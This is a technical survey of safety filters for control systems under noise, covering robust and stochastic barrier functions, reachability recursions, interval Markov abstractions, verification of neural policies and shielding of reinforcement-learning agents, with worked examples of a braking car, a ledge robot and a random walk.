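A barrier function h offers a way to filter actions without solving the game at run time. Suppose the command and the noise enter the dynamics linearly, so that h changes at the rate

p(x) + q(x)·(u + w),

where p is the rate without any action and q measures how strongly the action affects h. Noise of size up to b can lower this rate by at most |q|b. The robust condition is therefore

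p + q·u − |q|b ≥ −λh,

where λ > 0 sets how quickly h may fall. At the edge of the safe set, where h is zero, the condition forbids any further fall even under the worst noise.

The filter then finds the command u that minimises |u − u_policy|² subject to the robust condition. This is a quadratic program, meaning that the objective is quadratic and the constraints are linear. *Control Barrier Functions and Input-to-State Safety with Application to Automated Vehicles* (Alan, Taylor and colleagues, 2022) gives a closed-form solution for the case with a single constraint and no limits on the command. If the policy's command meets the condition, the filter leaves it unchanged. Otherwise, it adds the smallest multiple of q that restores the condition.

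For the car with b = 1, take h = d − v²/8. The condition becomes u ≥ 5 − 4λh/v, where u is the commanded braking. With λ = 1 per second and a speed of 10 m/s, the filter lets the policy coast at distances of 25 m or more. It requires braking of at least 2 m/s² at 20 m, 4 m/s² at 15 m, and the full 5 m/s² at 12.5 m. A shield that only checks whether the state is in the safe set would not intervene until about 13.5 m, and would then brake hard. A larger λ brings the filter closer to that behaviour.

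The engineer still has to find h. Oh and colleagues point out that most robust barrier functions certify only part of the robust kernel, often because they subtract a crude upper bound on the effect of the noise. A choice of h that ignores the actuator's limits can also fail outright.

### Learning the largest barrier function

Oh and colleagues prove that the value V of the game is a robust barrier function in discrete time and that it covers the whole kernel. Their filter accepts a command if V at the next state is at least β(V(x)) for every permitted noise value, where β is an increasing function with β(0) = 0 and β(r) ≤ r. With β(r) = 0.9r, for example, V may shrink by at most a tenth per step.

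If the system starts in a state with V ≥ 0, the filter always has at least one permitted command. From any such state x, the command with the best guaranteed margin leads to a state whose value is at least V(x), so at least one command passes the test. Every command that passes leads to another state with V ≥ 0, where the same argument applies.

This result applies to the exact V. For systems too large for a grid, the method trains three neural networks by reinforcement learning in a simulator. The first estimates the safety margin from the state, the command and the disturbance. The second is the controller, which is trained to raise that margin. The third receives the command and is trained to choose disturbances that lower the margin. The disturbance network is then trained further against many saved versions of the controller, so that it can respond to commands the final controller would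 not choose. This method uses the disturbance network for the safety filter, whereas other methods use an adversary to train the task policy.

On an inverted pendulum with two state variables, the learned set nearly matched the robust kernel computed on a grid and was much larger than the sets from two hand-made barrier functions. Each of the three methods was then simulated 20 times, starting near the edge of its set and under the worst disturbance found for its filter. Every run stayed safe, so the experiment doesn't show that the larger learned set reduces failures.

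The larger test used a simulated four-legged robot with 36 state variables. An adversary pushed its body with a force of up to 50 newtons at any point and in any direction, and a trial failed if a corner of the body came within 10 cm of the ground. The robot stayed safe in all 50 trials with the new filter, in 38% of trials with a filter that switches to a backup policy at the last moment, and in 16% with no filter.

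The 100% figure comes from fifty runs, which is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate of up to about 6%. The adversary in those runs was also the same disturbance network that the new filter uses to predict disturbances when it checks a command. Oh and colleagues prove a robustness property for the neural filter, but the proof assumes an exact value function and a disturbance network that is already locally worst-case, and it covers only disturbance policies similar to that network. They state that the neural version cannot rely directly on the theory of the exact solution, and recommend verifying it separately after training.

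### Disturbances with unlimited peaks

A bound on each noise value has to cover the largest peak, and the worst-case computation then assumes that the peak lasts forever. To avoid this, *LEAP-CBF* (Yu and Fan, 2026) instead limits the total effort of the disturbance, for example the integral of |w| over time, without limiting the size of any single peak.

J(x) is the least total noise effort that drives the system from x into the failure set while a fixed backup policy is in control. The engineer chooses a budget D. The filter lets the learned policy act while J is above D and otherwise switches to the backup policy. If the system starts with J ≥ D and the total noise effort stays below D, the system never fails.

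To see why, suppose it fails, and consider the last moment at which J equalled D. From then on the backup policy was in control. By the definition of J, causing a failure from that state takes an effort of at least D, but the disturbance's available effort was less than D.

The car example shows how a budget on total noise differs from a bound on each value. Let the backup policy be full braking. A given budget adds the most stopping distance when it is used in a single push at the start, because extra speed adds the most distance when the car is fastest. A push that adds D to the speed lengthens the stopping distance to (v + D)²/10, so at 10 m/s with a budget of 1 m/s, the car needs 12.1 m. That distance is enough even if the brakes fail completely for up to a fifth of a second. A bound on each value that allowed for such a failure would make every approach to the wall unsafe. For persistent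 noise, the bound requires less distance than the budget. A steady loss of 1 m/s² of braking during a 2.5-second stop uses up 2.5 m/s, and a budget of that size requires 15.6 m, while the ordinary bound requires 12.5 m.

As stated, the theorem stops applying once the disturbance's total effort reaches D, which will eventually happen if the noise never fades. But the proof only requires the effort to stay below D during each unbroken period when J is below D, so the total can restart from zero whenever the system returns to the threshold.

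So and colleagues approximate J by reinforcement learning, training an adversary that is penalized for every disturbance it uses. They ran each setting of each filter 200 times in simulation. In one task, a car had to steer past an obstacle under steering noise with a correlation time of half a second. Among settings that were safe in at least 95% of runs, the car reached the goal fastest with the new filter as the noise increased. In another task, a robot with a top speed of 0.6 m/s crossed a crowd of five agents moving at 0.9 m/s. Filters built on an ordinary bound gave too little protection when the bound was small and held up the robot when the bound was large. The new filter combined safety and completed crossings better than those filters did with any bound the researchers tried.

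It also did best on hardware, where a four-legged robot had to avoid a drone that kept turning towards it. These experiments support using a budget for brief, strong disturbances, but they do not extend the theorem to the network. The guarantees do not automatically carry over to the learned J, according to So and colleagues.

### When the noise exceeds the bound

Suppose a car's shield is computed for a noise bound of 1 m/s² and lets the car get within 12.5 m of a wall at 10 m/s before braking fully. If noise then reduces the braking by 2 m/s², the car slows at only 3 m/s² and would need another 4.2 m to stop. Its squared speed at the wall is 100 − 2 × 3 × 12.5 = 25, so it hits the wall at 5 m/s.

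A small error in the bound can cause a disproportionately fast impact. If the true loss is 1.1 m/s², the car would overshoot by only 0.3 m, but it hits the wall at 1.6 m/s. For small errors, the overshoot is roughly proportional to the excess noise, while the impact speed grows with its square root.

### Input-to-state safety

Kolathaya and Ames (2018) define a guarantee of limited overshoot in *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions*. They call a set input-to-state safe if a larger set around it is invariant under disturbances and shrinks back to the original as the disturbances shrink to zero.

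Suppose a filter ensures that h changes at a rate of at least −λh without noise, and then noise of size up to δ acts. The rate is now at least

−λh − |q|δ.

If |q| never exceeds some number M, this expression is at least zero when h = −Mδ/λ. At that level h cannot fall further, so the set h ≥ −Mδ/λ is invariant. The set grows in proportion to the disturbance.

Without a limit on |q|, there may be no larger set that works. Kolathaya and Ames give the example of a state x that changes at the rate −x + x²u and has to stay at or below 2. It does so when u = 0. But if a constant disturbance of 1 is added to u, x grows without limit from a starting value of 2, because the effect of the disturbance grows with x².

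Their remedy is to add q itself to the command. The rate of change of h is then at least

−λh + |q|² − |q|δ ≥ −λh − δ²/4,

since |q|² − |q|δ is smallest at |q| = δ/2. The set h ≥ −δ²/(4λ) is now invariant, and its growth follows the square of the disturbance. Halving the noise cuts the growth to a quarter. In the example, the state stays below 2.25 for a disturbance of 1.

*Safety Under State Uncertainty* combines the two kinds of protection by tightening the condition on h by γ₁|q| + γ₂|q|². Disturbances up to γ₁ then leave the original set invariant, and larger ones enlarge it gradually. The engineer needs the noise bound only to calculate the guarantee, not to build the controller. But strong settings make the controller too cautious when the errors are small. In a simulation with a small estimation error, they kept a robot near the middle of a corridor when it should have followed a winding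 path.

All these results assume that the actuator can deliver the extra command, but a car with its brakes fully on cannot brake harder. The enlarged set may also overlap the failure set, so the engineer has to place the line h = 0 far enough in front of the wall.

Alan and colleagues tested the approach on a heavy truck that had to keep a safe distance behind a braking vehicle. An ordinary barrier filter worked in simulation but failed consistently on the truck, whose acceleration lagged behind the command and differed from it by up to about 4 m/s². They then assumed this difference was at most 4.5 m/s² and added a term like that of Kolathaya and Ames, which they made stronger at short distances. With the chosen settings, the truck stayed at least 0.35 m beyond the required distance in all three runs.

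The theorem's guarantee was much weaker than the truck's actual performance. For those settings, it guaranteed only that the truck would fall no more than 4.4 m short of the required distance. With one version of the term that did not vary with distance, this limit was 152 m, although the truck always kept at least 3 m more than the required distance. Alan and colleagues call such guarantees "nearly meaningless". A stronger constant term reduced the limit to 40.5 m, but the truck then followed at about 50 m instead of the intended 25 m.

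### The price of the worst case

Critics call worst-case sets too cautious, and they are right when the noise is independent. Suppose the car's braking error takes a new independent value every tenth of a second, spread evenly between −1 and 1 m/s². Starting from 10 m/s, the car stops in about 10 m on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.3 m. If it started braking 11 m from an obstacle, it would crash in fewer than one stop in a thousand. The worst-case distance is 12.5 m because it assumes that the error stays at its worst value on every step.

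But that calculation assumes the errors are independent. If worn brakes always deliver 1 m/s² less than commanded, the error is still within the bound, and a car that starts braking at 11 m hits the wall at 3.5 m/s on every stop. The worst-case distance of 12.5 m is long enough even then. The truck's lag was also systematic, so treating it as independent noise would have understated the danger. An engineer with good evidence for the error distribution can compute a probability of staying safe and accept a smaller margin. Without such evidence, it is reasonable to keep the extra 1.5 m.

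Some of the caution comes from the certificate rather than from assuming worst-case noise. On the pendulum, the hand-made barrier functions covered far less than the robust kernel for the same noise bound, and a better certificate recovered most of the difference.

Worst-case sets don't require a noise distribution, but they do require a bound, which can be hard to guarantee. Alan and colleagues rounded up the largest difference they had measured, but a larger one could still occur on another day. Gaussian noise is unbounded, so it will eventually exceed any limit. A single step above the bound need not cause a crash. If the car loses 2 m/s² of braking instead of 1 for a tenth of a second at 10 m/s, it needs at most another 25 cm to stop, and it usually has that much left over from steps with mild noise.

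## Computing the probability of staying safe for a known noise distribution

A car whose braking errors are independent needs about 11 m to stop from 10 m/s if a one-in-a-thousand risk is acceptable, compared with 12.5 m in the worst case. That estimate was easy to compute because the car braked fully at every step. Most controllers choose each command in response to the noise so far, so computing their probability of staying safe requires a recursion.

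### The backward recursion

Let V(x, n) be the highest probability, over all controllers, of staying allowed for n more steps from state x. It is 0 in the failure set. For allowed states,

V(x, 0) = 1 and V(x, n + 1) = max over u of E[V(x′, n)],

where x′ is the random next state after command u, and E is the average over the noise. Abate, Prandini and colleagues, in *Probabilistic Reachability and Safety for Controlled Discrete Time Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (2008), proved that this recursion gives the right answer for systems that combine continuous motion with switches between modes. They illustrate it with a building in which only one heater can run at a time. Their model lets a command to switch heaters fail with some probability, which is a form of random replacement.

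The probabilistic safe set at level α consists of every state with V(x, H) ≥ α, where H is the horizon in steps. This set is the stochastic viability kernel of Doyen and De Lara.

Suppose a robot stands in one of three cells beside a ledge. Cell 1 borders the ledge, and cell 3 has a wall behind it. When told to hold, the robot stays in place with probability 0.92 and slips one cell towards the ledge with probability 0.08. When told to move away, it moves one cell away from the ledge with probability 0.8, stays in place with probability 0.1 and slips one cell towards the ledge with probability 0.1.

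With one step left, the robot can fall only from cell 1. Holding keeps it safe with probability 0.92 and moving away does so with probability 0.9, so holding is better. If the robot is in cell 1 with two steps left, holding twice gives 0.92 × 0.92 = 0.846. Moving away first gives 0.8 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.92 = 0.892, because a robot that reaches cell 2 cannot fall on the last step. The best command in cell 1 therefore depends on how many steps are left.

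| Steps left | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.92 (hold) | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.892 (move away) | 0.9936 (hold) | 1 |

Over two steps, the safe set at level 0.85 contains all three cells, the set at level 0.95 contains cells 2 and 3, and the set at level 1 contains only cell 3. The best controller needs only the current state and the number of steps left. Laurenti and Lahijanian prove that using earlier states or choosing commands at random cannot raise the safety probability.

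Schmid and Lygeros (2022), in *Probabilistic Reachability and Invariance Computation of Stochastic Systems using Linear Programming*, also replace the maximum over commands with a minimum, so that the recursion gives the safety probability under the worst possible controller. For the robot, this probability over two steps is 0.828 from cell 1 and 0.99 from cell 2. Any policy that chooses between these two commands, trained or not, therefore meets the 0.95 level from cell 2.

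A system that starts in the threshold set may have less than probability α of remaining in that set, even under the best controller. At level 0.95 the set consists of cells 2 and 3, but by the same calculation as for cell 1 and the ledge, a robot in cell 2 has at most a 0.892 chance of staying in those two cells for two steps. Gao, Johansson and Xie (2019), in *Computing Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets*, define a stricter set. From each of its states, some controller keeps the system inside the set for the required number of steps with probability at least α. To find it, they compute the threshold set, make it the new allowed set, and repeat until the set stops changing. For the robot at level 0.95, this removes cell 1, then cell 2, then cell 3, so no such set exists.

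### Errors in a known direction

The recursion is easy to compute for three cells, but most machines have continuous states, which would require an optimisation at infinitely many points. V is therefore usually computed only at the points of a grid. Schmid and Lygeros did this for a robot that turns to a commanded heading and then drives 3 m, with Gaussian noise in the heading. The robot had to reach one corner of a 50 m by 50 m room without hitting a wall. They divided the room into 1 m squares, allowed 18 headings, and estimated the transition probabilities from 1,000 simulated moves for each square and heading.

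They also rewrote the recursion as a linear program, which is an optimisation with a linear objective and linear constraints. The exact V is the smallest function that satisfies

V(x, n + 1) ≥ E[V(x′, n)] for every allowed state x and every command u,

so it is enough to minimise a weighted total of V under these constraints. This makes it possible to describe V by a few adjustable bumps instead of a grid. It did not save time here. For 20 steps, a 100 by 100 grid took 90 seconds, while 20 by 20 bumps took 5,355 seconds, mainly because the program drew new samples for its constraints at every step. Schmid and Lygeros acknowledge that the linear program is no more efficient than the recursion.

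The bumps also tended to give higher probabilities than the grid. This matters for a safety claim because an overestimate would make the system look safer than it is, and neither method has an error bound in this experiment. A certificate needs an approximation that never overstates the safety probability. Laurenti and Lahijanian show that the two main families of certificates, barrier functions and finite abstractions, both approximate the same recursion in this way.

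### The barrier bound

For a fixed controller, let F(x, n) be the probability of failing within n steps from state x. If x is in the failure set, F(x, n) = 1. For allowed states, F(x, 0) = 0 and F(x, n + 1) = E[F(x′, n)], where x′ is the next state and the expectation is over the noise.

Choose a function B that is never negative and is at least 1 throughout the failure set. Two numbers describe how well it works:

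- η is the highest value of B among the starting states.
- β is the largest expected rise of B in one step, E[B(x′)] − B(x), from any allowed state. If B never rises on average, β is 0.

The claim is that F(x, n) ≤ B(x) + nβ. It holds for n = 0, because B is at least 1 where F is 1 and at least 0 everywhere else. If it holds for n, then for any allowed state

F(x, n + 1) = E[F(x′, n)] ≤ E[B(x′)] + nβ ≤ B(x) + (n + 1)β.

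In the failure set, F is 1 and B is already at least 1. From any starting state, the system therefore stays allowed for H steps with probability at least

1 − (η + βH).

The number η measures how close to failure the system may start, and β measures how quickly the noise can push it closer. The proof replaces a recursion over all states and times with these two numbers, so the bound takes little computation. This also makes the bound less accurate, because β comes from the worst allowed state and the bound adds it at every step, even if the system is rarely in that state.

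### A random walk

Laurenti and Lahijanian compare methods on a system with no control. A point starts somewhere in [−0.25, 0.25] and must stay in [−1, 1] for 10 steps. Each step adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.1.

A reflection argument shows that this system stays safe with probability above 0.98. The worst start, 0.25, is 0.75 from the upper edge. Because the noise is symmetric, a point that crosses that edge has at least a one-half probability of being beyond it at step 10. The probability of crossing by step 10 is therefore at most twice the probability of being beyond the edge at step 10. The total noise over 10 steps has a standard deviation of 0.1 × √10 ≈ 0.316, so 0.75 is about 2.37 standard deviations, and the doubled probability is 1.8%. The lower edge adds less than 0.01%. Laurenti and Lahijanian give the true safety probability as 0.9884.

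The simplest barrier function for this walk is B(x) = x², which is 1 at both edges and larger outside. At each step, noise raises the expected value of B by the noise variance, so β is 0.01 everywhere. The highest value of B at any starting point is η = 0.25² = 0.0625. The probability of staying safe for 10 steps is therefore at least 1 − (0.0625 + 10 × 0.01) = 0.8375.

A good barrier function has to rise gradually so that no single state produces a large β. The indicator function, which is 1 in the failure set and 0 elsewhere, equals F(x, 0) exactly and gives η = 0, but it does not rise gradually. From a point at the edge of the allowed set, the next step leads out with probability one half, so β is 0.5 and the bound is 1 − 5 = −4. Since a probability cannot be negative, the indicator function certifies only a probability of 0.

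Computer searches improve little on the parabola x², which gives 0.8375. In the comparison, polynomials of degrees 12 and 16 both certify 0.8386, but the degree 4 polynomial certifies 0.8275 and the entry for degree 2 is 0.001. The numerical search evidently missed good solutions at degrees 2 and 4, since both degrees allow x².

More flexible functions would not raise the bound to 0.9884 either, because the same η and β must also give a valid bound for longer runs. From 0.25, the walk leaves the allowed set within 60 steps with a probability of about 39%, so η + 60β must be at least 0.39. Then η + 10β is at least a sixth of that, or 0.065, so this formula cannot certify more than about 0.935 for 10 steps, whatever the function.

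### Finding a barrier function

For most systems nobody can guess B, so engineers search for it within a family of functions, usually polynomials. The standard tool is sum-of-squares optimisation. A polynomial that equals a sum of squares cannot be negative, and engineers can search for such a sum with a semidefinite program, a kind of convex optimisation over matrices. The method requires the system's dynamics to be polynomial too.

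Amorese and Lahijanian (2025) tried to replace the semidefinite program with a linear one in *On Polynomial Stochastic Barrier Functions*. They write the polynomial in the Bernstein basis, where the smallest coefficient is a lower bound on the polynomial over a box. This bound approaches the polynomial's true minimum as the degree of the basis grows. The method converges well in theory, but in their experiments they had difficulty matching the results of sums of squares.

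A small example suggests why. The polynomial x² − x + 0.3 is positive between 0 and 1, with a minimum of 0.05. Writing it as the sum of squares (x − 0.5)² + 0.05 proves that it is positive. Its smallest Bernstein coefficient is −0.2 at degree 2 and still −0.03 at degree 4. The coefficients don't show that the polynomial is never negative until degree 5, when the smallest is 0.

Linear programming works better with piecewise constant barrier functions. *Piecewise Stochastic Barrier Functions* (Mazouz, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2024) divides the state space into regions and gives B a constant value in each. A linear program then finds the best values exactly. On the paper's benchmarks, which had up to eight state variables, these functions did better than sum-of-squares and neural network barriers.

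Neural networks are the most flexible family of barrier functions, but a network counts as a certificate only after its conditions have been checked at every state. In the experiments in *Safety Certification for Stochastic Systems via Neural Barrier Functions* (2022), neural barriers generally gave tighter bounds than sum-of-squares polynomials. On a linear system the bounds were similar, but the network took a few hours and the polynomial took minutes. On the random walk, a network with two hidden layers of 32 neurons certified a 0.802 probability of staying safe, which is lower than the parabola's bound.

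Another approach is to relax the condition on B. Chen, Li and Yin (2025), in *On the Construction of Barrier Certificates*, work with the condition

E[B(x′)] ≤ B(x)/α + β,

where α is a positive number that the engineer chooses. For α below 1, it lets B rise faster in states where B is already high. The bound on the failure probability becomes

B(x)/α^H + β(1 + 1/α + … + 1/α^(H−1)).

Earlier versions also required αβ − α + 1 ≥ 0. Chen and colleagues followed the proof through the recursion and found that this requirement matters only in the failure set, where the true failure probability is 1. They replaced it with the weaker condition that the final bound be at least 1 in that set.

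The first test uses the same random walk, started in [−0.1, 0.1] and run for 20 steps. With α = 1, the certified bound on the failure probability is 0.21, the same value as a hand calculation with x². With α = 0.96, the bound falls to 0.19, which an older certificate also achieves. The true failure probability is below 0.06, by the reflection argument. The second example multiplies the state by a random factor between −1.5 and 0.5 at each step, for 50 steps. The new condition lowered the best bound on the failure probability from 0.5903 to 0.5891, while the exact value is 0.2321. The new condition is more practical because it gives a valid bound for every α tested, whereas the older certificates each work only for some values.

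These results don't show how much of a weak lower bound on the safety probability is due to the system and how much is due to the proof. An upper bound would help to separate the two, and *Refined Barrier Conditions for Finite-Time Safety and Reach-Avoid Guarantees in Stochastic Systems* (2025) develops barrier-like conditions that provide one.

### Dividing the state space into cells

A finite abstraction gives lower and upper bounds on the probability of staying safe. It divides the allowed set into cells and treats the failure set as one more cell. The probability of moving from one cell to another depends on where in the first cell the system starts, so the engineer computes the lowest and highest values over all starting points. The result is an interval Markov chain, in which each transition probability is known only to lie between these two values.

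The recursion then runs over cells. To get an upper bound on the failure probability, it uses the worst distribution that fits the intervals and adds up to 1. Suppose that from some cell the intervals are 0 to 0.1 for the failure set, 0.2 to 0.4 for a cell near the edge, and 0.5 to 0.8 for a cell in the middle. The probability of failing within the remaining steps is 1, 0.1 and 0.01 from these three places, respectively. The worst distribution puts as much probability as possible on the most dangerous places first, giving 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5, and a failure probability of 0.145. The best distribution fills the safest places first, giving 0, 0.2 and 0.8, and a failure probability of 0.028. The true failure probability lies between these two values for every starting point in the cell. Sorting the destinations by danger is enough to find both distributions, so no general solver is needed.

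For the random walk, Laurenti and Lahijanian obtained these lower limits on the safety probability:

| Method | Certified probability |
|---|---|
| Indicator function as barrier | 0 |
| 20 cells, each 0.1 wide | 0.751 |
| Neural barrier | 0.802 |
| Fourth-degree polynomial barrier | 0.8275 |
| Sixteenth-degree polynomial barrier | 0.8386 |
| 100 cells, each 0.02 wide | 0.975 |
| True value | 0.9884 |

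The coarse grid does worse than the polynomials. Its cells are as wide as the standard deviation of the noise, so the transition probabilities vary a lot within each cell. The intervals also allow combinations of probabilities that no single starting point could produce, such as the highest chance of going left together with the highest chance of going right.

Smaller cells reduce both problems. If L measures how fast the transition probabilities change with the starting state, cells of width δ add an error of at most about Lδ per step, or HLδ over a run of H steps. This error goes to zero as δ does, so the bounds converge to the true probability. Barrier functions have no such guarantee in general, because β is a worst case over the whole allowed set, however good the function is.

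The price is the number of cells. To guarantee an error of at most ε with n state variables, the proof requires about

(lHL/ε)ⁿ

cells, where l is the width of the allowed set. For the random walk, L is about 4, so an error of 0.01 would require 8,000 cells. In practice 100 cells came within 0.014. Laurenti and Lahijanian therefore advise computing the upper and lower limits and looking at the gap instead of relying on this formula. But the exponent is real. A system with two variables and 100 cells for each has 10,000 cells and up to 100 million pairs of cells, each with its own interval. The recursion must also solve one small problem per cell and step, while a barrier function takes a single optimisation.

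An older variant represents each cell by one point and replaces the system with an ordinary Markov chain, as in the two-step scheme of Abate, Katoen and colleagues. It takes less computation because it does not search for the lowest and highest transition probabilities. According to Laurenti and Lahijanian, however, the error bound for such chains generally grows in proportion to the number of steps and is usually looser than the bound from the intervals.

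Cells are also better suited to designing a controller. In each cell, the recursion can select the command with the lowest worst-case failure probability, and the resulting controller approaches the best possible one as the cells shrink. With barrier functions, the best B and the best controller depend on each other. Searching for both at once is generally a non-convex problem, so current methods alternate between them and may stop at a poor solution.

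### A cheaper answer for one moment in time

Some systems have too many variables to divide their state space into cells, and no convenient barrier function. For such systems in continuous time, Jafarpour, Liu and Chen (2024), in *Probabilistic Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Control Systems*, treat the noise separately. They compute the reachable set without noise, using any existing method, and then enlarge it by a radius. At a given time, the noisy path is within that radius of the noise-free path with probability at least 1 − δ.

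The new bound is useful because the radius grows slowly as δ shrinks. It grows like √log(1/δ), so reducing the risk from one in a hundred to one in a million increases the radius by a factor of about 1.7. Under earlier bounds, which grew like √(1/δ), the same reduction made the radius 100 times as large.

The guarantee covers only a single moment. To cover a run of H checks, an engineer can divide the permitted risk by H and use that smaller δ at each check. The radius grows slowly as δ shrinks, so this is practical, but the guarantee still doesn't cover the time between checks.

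### When the policy is a given neural network

So far the controller was either free to choose its commands or simple enough to ignore. A trained network fixes the command in every state, so the recursion no longer includes a maximum over commands. However, to find the transition probabilities from a cell, the engineer now needs to know every command the network could issue there.

Interval bound propagation bounds the network's commands over a cell by passing ranges through the network instead of single numbers. It starts with the range of each state variable in the cell, computes the range of each neuron in the first layer, and continues layer by layer to the output. The resulting range is guaranteed to contain every command the network can output for states in the cell, but it can be much wider than necessary.

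Even an exact range of commands loses information about how the command depends on the state. Suppose the next state is x + u + w and the policy is u = −x, so x + u is always 0. In the cell from 0.4 to 0.6, the commands range from −0.6 to −0.4. Given only these two ranges, x + u could be anywhere from −0.2 to 0.2. Smaller cells reduce this error. Linear bounds also reduce it, because they preserve the relation between state and command. For example, if u is within 0.01 of −x, then x + u is within 0.01 of 0. *Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Dynamic Systems via Stochastic Barrier Functions* (2022) uses such bounds for networks that model the dynamics. It encloses the network between two linear functions in each cell and then searches for a polynomial barrier.

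Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, verify neural policies with a second neural network as the certificate. They ask for more than safety: the system must reach a target set without failing first, with probability at least ρ. The certificate is a positive function that

- is at most 1 in every starting state,
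- is at least 1/(1 − ρ) in the failure set, and
- falls on average by some fixed amount at each step until the system reaches the target, as long as its value is below 1/(1 − ρ).

To see why this works, suppose ρ = 0.999999. The function must then be at least one million in the failure set, while its average starts at no more than 1 and never rises. If the probability of failure were above one in a million, those failures alone would lift the average above 1. The steady fall also ensures that the system eventually reaches the target or fails.

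Unlike the earlier barrier bound, this bound does not contain β, so the guarantee does not weaken with time. This is possible because the task ends when the system reaches the target, so it does not have to stay safe under persistent noise indefinitely.

The third condition is difficult to check at every state. The verifier computes the expected next value at the centre of each cell and requires it to be below the cell's lowest value by a margin. This margin is the cell size times a constant that grows with the steepness of the certificate, the dynamics and the policy. A certificate that rises from 1 to 1,000,000 between the starting states and the failure set has to be very steep, so the cells have to be tiny.

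Badings and colleagues therefore train the network to represent the logarithm of the certificate, which needs to rise only from 0 to about 13.8. They also compute tighter limits on the steepness of the networks, and divide a cell further only when doing so could make the check succeed. With these changes they verified policies at probabilities of up to 99.9999%.

The result applies to a mathematical model of the system with a known noise distribution, a bounded state space and bounded noise. An engineer whose system has Gaussian noise would have to truncate the distribution and account for larger disturbances separately. The verified policy may also differ from the one the engineer supplied, because when the verifier finds states that violate the conditions, the method uses them to retrain the certificate and the policy together, then checks both again.

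## Putting a shield around a learned policy

A certificate for a trained network holds only for that network, so further training invalidates it, but a shield can stay in place while the policy changes. The designer has to decide how the shield corrects an action and how it allows for noise that disturbs the action after the correction.

### Masking, replacement and projection

Suppose a robot moves along a raised platform and must stay within 1 m of the platform's middle. At each step it can move up to 0.5 m in either direction. When the robot is at 0.8 m, a shield that ignores noise can permit any command from −0.5 to 0.2 m. If the policy outputs a command of 0.5 m, the shield can prevent the move in three ways. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) calls them masking, replacement and projection.

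Masking removes the commands above 0.2 from the policy's options before it chooses. This is simple with a short list of actions, because the mask can set the probability of each blocked action to zero and scale up the others. If a policy gives three actions probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the mask blocks the first, the other two get 0.6 and 0.4. Continuous commands are harder to mask. Krasowski and colleagues shrink the policy's whole range of commands to fit a permitted range, but their method requires both ranges to have the same centre. On the platform, the method would allow only commands from −0.2 to 0.2, so the robot would also lose every fast move back towards the middle.

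Replacement and projection act after the policy has chosen. Replacement discards the proposed 0.5 and executes a permitted command instead, either a random one or the backup policy's command, which here would be −0.5. Alshiekh and colleagues suggest a refinement in which the policy submits a ranked list of actions and the shield executes the first permitted one. Projection executes the permitted command closest to the proposal, here 0.2. The barrier-function filter for noise with a known bound is also a projection, since it changes the policy's command as little as its condition allows.

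Masking requires certifying every action the policy might choose, while replacement requires only one certified alternative. Projection requires solving an optimisation problem at every step, and Krasowski and colleagues found that small numerical errors could leave that problem without a solution. Projection also tends to put the system on the edge of the safe set, where fewer commands are permitted at the next step.

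A 2022 study compared the three methods on two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum and stabilising a drone that flies in a vertical plane under bounded disturbances. The researchers used five learning algorithms and trained each one ten times. Shielded policies never broke the safety limits, while unshielded policies still broke them after training had converged. On the drone task, replacement earned the highest average reward and intervened least often. Rewards rose further when training included a penalty for each action the shield corrected. Both tasks are small, and the researchers ask for harder benchmarks before anyone ranks the methods in general.

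Designers must also decide whether to add the shield during training or only afterwards. Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues (2023) tested both in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems*. In one task, a car had to follow another as closely as possible without hitting it. A policy trained with the shield had an average cost of 6,912, compared with 11,371 for a policy that received the shield after training. Choosing the replacement actions to minimise cost reduced the second figure only to 10,768, probably because a policy trained without a shield learns to rely on actions that the shield later blocks. The shields were built from simulations and were not proven safe, although none of those used in the comparison failed in a million test episodes with random actions.

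A policy trained with a shield can still need the shield after training. Alshiekh and colleagues point out that if the shield corrects actions after the policy chooses them, the policy may keep proposing unsafe actions indefinitely, even if it was penalised for them during training.

Later work has tried to find better replacement actions. Banerjee, Biswas and Rahmani (2024), in *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, note that backup policies often hinder the task because they ignore it. Their planner chooses recovery actions using the policy's own estimates of long-term reward. Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025), in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, say that a robot with a conventional shield can also oscillate at the edge of the safe set or get stuck before it reaches its goal. Their shield simulates several steps ahead,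 including its own future corrections, and uses the results to choose among safe actions. They designed it for policies shielded only at deployment, the case where Brorholt and colleagues had found the largest losses.

### Noise before and after the shield

Reinforcement learning often adds random noise to the policy's choices so that it tries new actions. If the shield comes after this step, it checks the noisy command, so this noise cannot cause an unsafe action. Motor errors and wheel slip occur after the shield has approved the command.

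A simulation can easily apply the noise and the shield in the wrong order. If an experimenter adds noise to the policy's output and then passes the result through the shield, no failures will occur, however strong the noise is. This test is no evidence that the shield protects against motor errors, because those occur after the shield has acted.

When noise with a known bound b acts after the shield, a command may pass only if every action within b of it is safe. Krasowski and colleagues apply the same rule to bounded disturbances in general. Their shield computes all the states that could follow an action and allows the action only if all of them are in the safe set. If the safe set has flat faces, the check is quick. For each face, the shield takes the predicted next state, adds the largest push the noise could give towards that face, and tests whether the result is still inside.

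On the platform, the permitted commands shrink as the bound grows:

| Noise bound | Permitted commands at 0.8 m | Permitted commands at 1 m |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 to 0.2 | −0.5 to 0 |
| 0.2 m | −0.5 to 0 | −0.5 to −0.2 |
| 0.5 m | −0.5 to −0.3 | −0.5 only |
| 0.6 m | none | none |

If the noise bound is 0.6 m, the noise can exceed the robot's strongest correction. A robot at the edge might fall on the next step, so the edge is no longer safe. Positions from which the noise could carry the robot to the edge are not safe either, and the shrinking procedure removes the last remaining positions on its sixth pass. In the worst case, the noise pushes a robot from the middle to 0.6 m away on the first step. The robot then drifts another 0.1 m on each later step, despite steering back as hard as it can, and falls on the sixth.

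The safe set and the check must use the same noise bound. At 10 m from the wall and 10 m/s, the car stays in the noise-free safe set only if it brakes fully. If its brakes may fall short by 1 m/s², a shield that combines the noise-free set with a noise-aware check will reject every command, including full braking. The shield then has no command to execute, because it let the car get too close on earlier steps.

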